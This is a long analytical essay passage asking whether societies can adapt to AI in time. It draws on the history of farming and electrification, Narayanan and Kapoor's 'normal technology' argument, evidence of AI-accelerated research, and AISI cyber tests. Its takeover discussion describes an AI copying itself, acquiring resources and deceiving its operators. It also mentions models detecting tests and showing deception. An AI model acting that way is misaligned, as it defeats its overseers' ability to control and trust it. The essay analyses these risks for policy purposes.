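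Eating more starch also changed people's genes, since people who ate more grain could benefit from more amylase, the enzyme that starts to break down starch in the mouth. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, counted amylase genes in 533 ancient genomes from Europe and the Near East. Over 12,000 years, the average number of copies of the salivary amylase gene per person rose by about 2.9. The share of chromosomes with extra amylase genes rose from about 12% to about 86%. Selection seems to have been strongest between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and has almost stopped since. Extra copies may also be harmful, since other researchers have linked them to tooth decay.

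People used milk before they evolved the ability to digest it easily as adults. *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia* describes traces of milk fat in Anatolian pots from at least the seventh millennium BC, and evidence from herd management that dairying may be older. *Fatty acid specific δ13C values reveal earliest Mediterranean cheese production* reports cheese-making 7,200 years ago at Pokrovnik, in today's Croatia, when European farmers still lacked the lactase variant. Cheese and yoghurt contain much less milk sugar than fresh milk, so adults could eat them with little trouble.

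A village could learn to make cheese within a few seasons, and nobody had to die for the skill to spread. The genetic variant spread only because people without it left fewer surviving children, generation after generation. Over 6,000 years, even a 2% advantage adds up to a great many early deaths and children never born.

### Why people kept farming

One reason people kept farming, even if it made many of them less healthy, is that the population could grow while its members got sicker. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to estimate how the population changed in the central Mediterranean, where farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. The population boomed for some 600 years after farming arrived and then declined for about a thousand. Average height reached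 its lowest point around 6,500 years ago, after a long fall that had begun well before farming.

Wells and Stock explain the combination by how the body divides its energy. Energy used to fight infection or have children can't also be used to grow taller. Farming supplied more calories, but from a narrower range of foods, and settled life exposed people to more disease. They argue that in response, people's bodies put more energy into immunity and reproduction and less into growth. Women had children closer together, and the extra births outnumbered any extra deaths.

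Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that women in a foraging group have a child every four and a half years for 18 years, or four children each, and that half of the children live to become parents. The population stays level. Farming women have a child every three years over the same period, or six each, but only 40% of the children live to become parents. That is 2.4 per woman, so the population grows by a fifth each generation. After ten generations, a valley that began with 200 farmers would have more than 1,200, even though their children were more likely to die young than the foragers' children.

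By then the people in the valley could not go back. If wild food had fed 200 people, a return to foraging would leave a thousand of them to starve. Most of them would also not know how to forage, and they would have cleared much of the land their ancestors foraged on. This could happen without any generation choosing it, as long as each one kept farming and having children.

Private property made farming even harder to leave. In *Coevolution of Farming and Private Property During the Early Holocene* (2013), the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue that farming was at first no more productive than foraging, so higher output can't explain why people took it up. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared most of their food. Someone who spent months clearing and planting a field would have had little reason to do it again if everyone shared the harvest. Farming therefore needed private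 property, but private property made little sense for foragers, because wild game is much harder to mark and guard than crops, houses and tame animals. In Bowles and Choi's simulations, farming and property rarely got started, but when they appeared together, each helped the other last.

If they are right, a family that wanted to stop farming would have had to give up its field and stored grain. It might have found that its neighbours now claimed the land where it hoped to hunt.

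Perhaps farmers also had good reasons to stay. Stored grain can carry a family through a bad winter, and skeletons can make farmers look worse off than they were. Many illnesses take time to mark the bones, so someone who died of a fever within a week may leave a cleaner skeleton than someone who survived ten years of poor health. *In the shadow of Moundville* (Shuler, Hodge and colleagues), a study of 11 sites in Alabama and Mississippi from AD 500 to 1200, found some support for this view. Growing food may have relieved some hardship there, and people who survived childhood seem to have been better off. But children show signs of earlier weaning, and anaemia was more common at the farmsteads.

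It is doubtful that farming made hunger less likely overall. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* concludes that early farming increased the risk of famine, and a village that lived mainly on one crop could lose nearly everything to a single blight. The evidence shows that early farmers' children grew badly in many places, though not that early farmers were worse off in every way. A family could also value its stored grain and still have no way to leave.

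### What the comparison with AI can support

Farming plainly fits the premise that societies adapted to earlier technologies without an existential catastrophe (P1). It is a poor example of P2, which says that they managed this because they had time to notice the damage and respond. Early farmers had thousands of years, but a woman in 5000 BC could not have known that foragers had been taller, or that crowded villages were making her children ill. People did respond to problems they could see, as the cheese-makers did. Much of the remaining adaptation came from natural selection, which reduces harm only because some people die early or have fewer children. This record suggests that humanity is hard to wipe out slowly, but it is weak evidence of whether people would handle a new danger well.

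A defender of the argument from past adaptation could point out that farming eventually made people better off. People in rich countries today are taller and live far longer than early farmers did, and without farming there would be no cities, vaccines or universities. But most of those gains came thousands of years after the harms and went to other people. They also came because later generations were still free to improve sanitation, medicine and farming itself. If people lost their influence over society for good, as the argument from harmful adaptation predicts, they could not count on a similar recovery.

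The same history gives that argument some support. Families took steps that made sense at the time but together removed the alternative, much as H2 and H4 describe for AI. Population growth was also a misleading sign of well-being, because it was fastest in some of the periods when people were in poor health. Figures for AI use or economic growth could mislead in the same way. But farmers came to depend on wheat without handing it any decisions. Some people gained power over others as farming societies grew, but people still ran those societies. Farming is therefore evidence that people can become unable to give up a useful technology, but not that they then lose control of their affairs.

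The comparison fails most clearly on speed. People will adapt to AI mainly by learning and by changing their rules and organisations, so we can't use the 6,600 years that a gene variant needs to estimate how long they will take. Cheese-making, a learned way to reduce the lactose in milk, is a better precedent than the lactase variant. A hospital that finds its staff trusting a faulty AI system can change its procedures within a month.

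Fast cultural change can also close off alternatives faster. The imaginary valley's population took ten generations to reach six times what its wild food could support, whereas a company can take only a year to dismiss the people who know how to work without AI. Farming spread slowly enough that foragers and farmers lived on the same continent for thousands of years, and a failure in one valley left other ways of life intact elsewhere. An AI service can reach most of the world within months of its release, so many places could give up the same alternatives at the same time.

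## Whether societies adapt as fast as AI changes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known defence of the premise that AI will leave people time to notice problems and respond (P3). They base it largely on how slowly useful technologies have spread in the past. An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital may take years to change how its wards work, and they think the hospital's pace matters far more.

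### Four stages with different speeds

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
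| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation: products that use the methods | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with professionals | Methods that usually work may still be too unreliable |
| Adoption by people and firms | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
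| Diffusion through society | Highly personalised services | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The argument starts from the idea that a new method does little good or harm until somebody uses it. First, a company has to turn the method into a reliable product, and people have to learn what the product is good for. The largest effects come only when whole organisations rearrange their work around it. These later stages depend on people, so faster invention can't speed them up much.

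Suppose a technique takes two years to invent and three to turn into a dependable product, and an industry then needs fifteen years to reorganise around it. If AI cut the first step to a month, the whole process would still take about 18 years instead of 20.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of the gap between a method and a working product. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a car that learns by making mistakes on real roads can kill someone. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours.

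Employment also doesn't always follow AI capability. Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the expected growth to any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

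### How long earlier adjustments took

The essay's main historical example is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor still had the shaft, the belts and a building designed around them, so he gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings.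 But this often required building a new factory when many of the old ones still worked. American manufacturing productivity didn't start growing quickly until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

That delay mostly postponed benefits, but protections against harm can also be delayed. The sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922) for the period after a technology changes but before customs or laws adapt to it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machines were injuring many American workers by about 1870, but the law still came from a time of small workshops and hand tools. An injured worker generally had to prove that the employer was at fault, and could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Most states did not pass laws guaranteeing compensation until after 1910, also about 40 years late.

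A law may not end the lag, either. In 1802, the British Parliament passed its first act to protect children in cotton mills. It did not create paid inspectors to enforce such rules until 1833, after many of the children the first act was meant to protect had grown up.

Wages in the same period show how long a society can get richer before most of its members do. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices:

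| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by the time wages began to catch up. Allen attributes the delay more to investment than to slow institutions. In his account, the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income, and wages rose faster once owners had invested enough of those profits. Economic historians still disagree about how far wages lagged, and Gregory Clark's figures show faster wage growth over the period.

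These cases support the claim that societies adapt to major technologies (P1), but they also suggest a weakness in the diffusion argument. Slow organisations delay safety rules as well as the spread of a technology. Whether people have enough time to adapt depends on how fast the technology spreads relative to the rules. American factories took decades to install machinery, but they still had it long before the states agreed on who should pay when it injured workers.

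### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study behind these figures estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But chatbots are free to try, unlike the expensive computers of the 1980s.

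AI use has grown a lot since then. By May 2026, AI accounted for 6.3% of US work hours, according to the survey Nordqvist reports. If the two figures are comparable, the share rose at least 1.8-fold in 21 months, but the earlier estimate was so imprecise that the rise could be more than twelvefold. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Edelman found that near-daily use is growing even faster.

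Much of this use adds to what people do without replacing anyone. In Census Bureau figures from June 2025, 57% of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*, 2026).

Sales figures look much less like slow diffusion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Customers who pay that much more are probably doing more than trying the product out. But revenue can also grow quickly because a few industries, such as software, buy a lot.

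Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. In one survey, most doctors reported using AI, but this included those who used it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

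Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, unlike the early internet. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet at home had to wait until they could afford a computer, and many had practised at work or at a friend's house before then. The early internet was also slow and had few websites, so people learned its risks while they were still using it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor think the immediate release of AI features makes adoption feel much faster than it is. It also removes a period of practice that helped people adapt to earlier technologies, which is a small point against P3.

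### How fast AI itself is changing

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced one of the closest outside looks at the pace of AI research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave METR access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, the company's computing power and its staff surveys over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

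The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. An AI model first learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since 2022, using a sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

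Two anonymous commentators on the forum LessWrong give less dramatic explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it succeeded, the gains from two years of ordinary human research may have arrived all at once. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models had already begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 could be the same advance arriving later. If either is right, progress has sped up but need not keep accelerating.

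Test scores have also risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version of the test, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% without it.

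Narayanan and Kapoor's general reply to results like these is that passing the bar exam doesn't make an AI model a good lawyer, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They also argue that the easiest work to test is often the least like what professionals do. This is a fair objection to treating a score of 79% as the ability to do 79% of a job. But a rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months shows that an apparent weakness in AI can disappear before an organisation has finished planning around it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to notice trouble early.

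The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total in use has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Newer chips also run AI more efficiently. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

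### What happens while a rule is in preparation

Suppose that something doubles every nine months and that a rule about it takes five years to make. Five years is 60 months, so the number of doublings is 60 / 9, or about 6.67:

growth = 2^(60/9) ≈ 102

The quantity grows about a hundredfold in the five years before the rule takes effect. Halving the delay to two and a half years would limit that growth to tenfold.

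Five years is not unusual. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements set to apply later. At the same rate, growth over those 40 months alone would be about 22-fold. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for the kind of model behind it.

A hundredfold increase in computing power need not cause a hundredfold increase in harm from AI. Much of the extra computing power is used to serve more customers or do the same tasks more cheaply. A model trained with a hundred times the computing power is better, but nowhere near a hundred times as capable on most tests. People can also make each use safer. If AI use in clinics grew a hundredfold while the rate of serious errors per use fell to a fiftieth of its earlier level, the number of serious errors would double.

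Harm can also grow faster than computing power. A model that gets nine steps of a ten-step cyberattack right may do no damage, while a slightly better one may finish the attack. The calculation is therefore best read as a warning that rules tied to particular models or amounts of computing power may be out of date before they apply. A rule that makes a hospital liable for injuries, whatever software it uses, would stay relevant much longer.

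Some rules also arrive quickly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the curbs on trading that followed. About five weeks after the crash, regulators approved the first new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far. They could act quickly because the damage was obvious, a regulator already had the power to act, and the exchanges could carry out its orders. Where nobody has clear responsibility, or where experts can't agree that AI caused the harm, rules might take more than five years.

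### The economy in late 2026

American economic data from the end of 2026 mostly fit slow diffusion. Unemployment was 4.0%, low by historical standards, though hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

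The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". So the clearest effect of AI on output so far comes from building and equipping data centres, which would have raised GDP even if nobody had yet found much use for the models.

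These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because national statistics record a change only after most firms have made it. An economist looking for the effect of electricity in the productivity figures of 1910 would have found very little, even though the biggest gains came soon after. A layoff count would also miss employers that stopped hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

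GDP and employment figures are also poor ways to detect these risks. A dangerous AI system inside one company would barely affect them. The figures also would not show who makes the decisions in a firm that has kept all its staff.

### When slow diffusion protects less

The diffusion argument assumes that one group invents a technology and others slowly learn to use it. AI companies are an exception because they are among the heaviest users of their own models. Their engineers know the models well, can change them as needed, and don't have to wait for a supplier or a sales team. Much of their work is code, which computers can often check automatically. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an observation that the companies also have stronger models than they sell. National surveys can't detect how quickly one company adopts AI, because its staff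 are a tiny share of the workforce.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training, which hasn't sped up, and partly from better methods. So the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. To find better methods, a company needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that the two matter equally:

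speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase fourfold to double the speed and ninefold to triple it. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses an increase of about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain, and it also includes all the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

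The worry is that AI progress could feed on itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research, and the research produces better models. This loop doesn't depend on institutions such as banks or schools adopting AI. Davidson thinks the key question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that AI self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the technology. However capable a model is, drug trials still take time and laws on medical devices still apply. This is a strong argument against the prediction that AI will transform the whole economy in a year or two. It is weaker against the danger that a company can't understand or control its own newest model, which could arise long before a drug trial ended.

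In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI was nowhere near improving itself, and this now looks doubtful. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI, which is met if progress is going twice as fast or the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026 the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed an early-warning threshold in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

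A takeover might not need wide adoption either. An AI system that could copy itself, get money and computing power, and deceive its operators would need a foothold in only a few places, perhaps only in the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that nobody gives an untested system important powers. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They expect a system to be given more responsibility only after it has behaved well at the previous level.

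This is a fairly good description of how a careful hospital buys equipment. But it relies on a model's behaviour in small tasks predicting its behaviour in large ones, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect with the help of AI. They may be right, but then the protection comes from how well developers detect deception, and slow diffusion adds little.

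Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis. The omission matters because an army can adopt a weapon by order, under pressure from a rival and in secret. Customers and courts would have little chance to slow its adoption.

### Whether AI could speed up adaptation

People can use AI to help them adapt to it. Programmers can ask it to look for weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, and officials can use it to read ten thousand responses to a public consultation. AI could also reduce the cost of reorganising a firm, which was the slow part of adopting electricity. A factory owner in 1900 needed a new building, whereas a firm today may only need new software, and AI can write much of that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative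 technology.

How much AI can speed up adaptation depends on which part of the work causes the delay. Suppose a rule takes five years: one for research and drafting, and four for negotiation, voting and hiring inspectors. If AI cut the first year to almost nothing, something that doubles every nine months would still grow about 40-fold before the rule took effect, compared with about 100-fold otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence suggests that AI may not shorten the slowest parts. They report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up, and mention that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone knows the problems this causes.

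Faster adaptation also complicates their argument, because if AI makes it easy for firms to reorganise, it will spread faster and society will lose some of the time that slow diffusion was supposed to provide. Firms would probably benefit first, since managers can change a company's procedures without new legislation. For now, a shortage of chips may hold them back. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

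The remaining option is to slow the technology down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on the company's behalf and published Anthropic's own figures. Progress in understanding AI would then determine how fast companies could build it. But each company would decide for itself when it understood its models well enough, with competitors close behind. Kaplan also points out that loss reflects only the first stage of training. A later stage teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without getting closer to a limit based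 on loss alone.

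## When adaptation prevents disasters

Slowing AI down would give people more time, but they would still have to use it well. The premise that they will (P4) gets much of its support from cases such as road safety, where societies made a technology much less harmful without giving it up. In most of these cases, people learned from one accident how to prevent the next. That would work for some AI disasters, but not for one that left people with no power to respond.

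### From a capability to a disaster

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to serious harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it dangerously. That use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage, or "impact". Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages by changing what companies build or who can use it. Adaptation covers the other three. People can prevent dangerous uses by making them harder or riskier, defend themselves so that fewer attempts succeed, and remedy the damage when one does.

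One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent emails tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The first harm occurs when one employee gives away a password and the criminal gets into the company's files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

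The company could make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details private, and a real prospect of prison might deter the criminal. It could also train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Planting misleading documents among the real ones could limit the damage from a theft. Governments could help by giving the company's engineers less reason to work for the foreign buyer, who may need their practical knowledge to make sense of the files. For ordinary fraud, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post from the same research team, suggests insurance or compensation for victims.

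These measures work together because the expected loss is a product:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × cost of each success

Suppose a firm faces 1,000 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs £50,000. The expected loss is £500,000. If AI makes attempts ten times as common and twice as likely to succeed, the loss rises to £10 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success would cut it to £1.25 million. That is an eighth of the loss without those reductions, but still two and a half times the loss before AI.

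Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they help. If some risk remains, they repeat the cycle. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep doing this.

The first step can come before any harm. For example, US research agencies paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. The third step can take much longer. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its danger was widely understood. Adapting to AI may be harder still because AI often contributes to harm indirectly. If a bank's AI system starts turning down more loans in one town, the residents may never find out why their businesses are closing.

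### When societies learn from failure

Learning from failure is easiest when people can see the harm, trace it to a cause, and respond faster than it grows. It is also easier when society survives with the means to respond and similar failures happen often enough to show whether a response works.

| Case | Visible | Traceable | Survivable for society | Repeated | Slower than the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
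| Road deaths | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Every day | Not at first |
| Air crashes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Early internet worms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only between outbreaks |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly not | After decades | Yes | Continuous | No |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Only near misses | No |

Road crashes in the United States killed about 24 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 4.7 in 1970 and 1.1 in 2010. Annual deaths still rose for much of that time because people drove more, and they peaked at over 54,000 in 1972. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits the later fall partly to seatbelts, crumple zones and changing attitudes to drink-driving. By 2021, the death rate per 100 million miles had risen again to about 1.4.

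Flying improved even more. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a risk of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement overall. Investigators examine every major crash, and airlines around the world can use what they find. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it burst. They found that the metal had weakened with use, and designers elsewhere learned from the result.

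Even in aviation, people may not adapt enough after one failure to prevent another. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and most of the world's regulators let the model keep flying until a second one crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread far too fast for anyone to respond during an outbreak. The Morris worm of 1988 reached perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. In 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. But the internet recovered from both, and people could prepare for the next worm. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the US government had funded an emergency response team. Preparation was still patchy in 2003, when many machines lacked a fix that Microsoft had published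 six months before Slammer spread.

Leaded petrol did its damage slowly, but for a long time few people could see the damage. It went on sale in 1923, and the deaths of factory workers who made the additive caused a public outcry the next year. The harm from small doses in exhaust fumes was much harder to notice, because a child who lost a few IQ points to lead looked like any other child. The industry also paid for much of the research into whether its product was safe. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People eventually corrected the mistake, but only after lead had harmed several generations of children.

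A full nuclear war could leave no government able to act on its lessons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so governments have had to learn mainly from near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. In 1983 reflected sunlight caused a Soviet warning system to report American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

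AI could cause all these kinds of harm. If an AI system crashed a delivery drone, investigators could examine the wreckage. A slow loss of skills among people who use AI would be harder to notice, like the harm from lead in the air.

### Resilience or restriction

Governments could instead try to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on this. Nuclear controls took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and hostile states can match the leading models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to decide which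 models anyone could publish, and its controls would have to become more intrusive over time.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target than restrict access to AI. When worms threatened the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers, and programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years. Attackers can use these programs too, but defenders have the advantage of fuller access to their own systems. The same approach could work against biological weapons. Someone who gets instructions from an AI model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders they receive.

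The case for resilience does not depend on slow diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They also accept that worms gave attackers an advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that AI could do the same to schools, hospitals and power grids.

Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience approach has no single barrier whose failure would expose everyone, but it needs thousands of organisations to act, and an attacker can look for the ones that haven't. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little about resilience, which they attribute to its difficulty with ordinary policymaking. That difficulty explains the neglect, but it also weakens P4, because a good response only helps if someone carries it out.

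Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, also doubts that restrictions can last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes the most advanced AI at any given time from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models need ever more computing power, so governments can keep track of who can build them. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, so a model that once needed one of the world's best computing clusters may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

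Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the ability is widely available. Better forecasts can make it start earlier, and delaying the release of models that anyone can download can make it end later. For example, if experts see an ability coming six months before a company achieves it, and downloadable models catch up five months after the company, defenders have 11 months to adapt.

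Toner therefore disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan less than the words "resilience" and "restriction" suggest. Toner supports some delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. All three reject trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading.

### A few months to prepare

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured part of this period for hacking. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep control of. The best downloadable models in its tests were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Once such a model is public, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old computers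 would be less than halfway through when the downloadable models caught up.

The leading models have also improved quickly. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests on a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while an older OpenAI model failed every time (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

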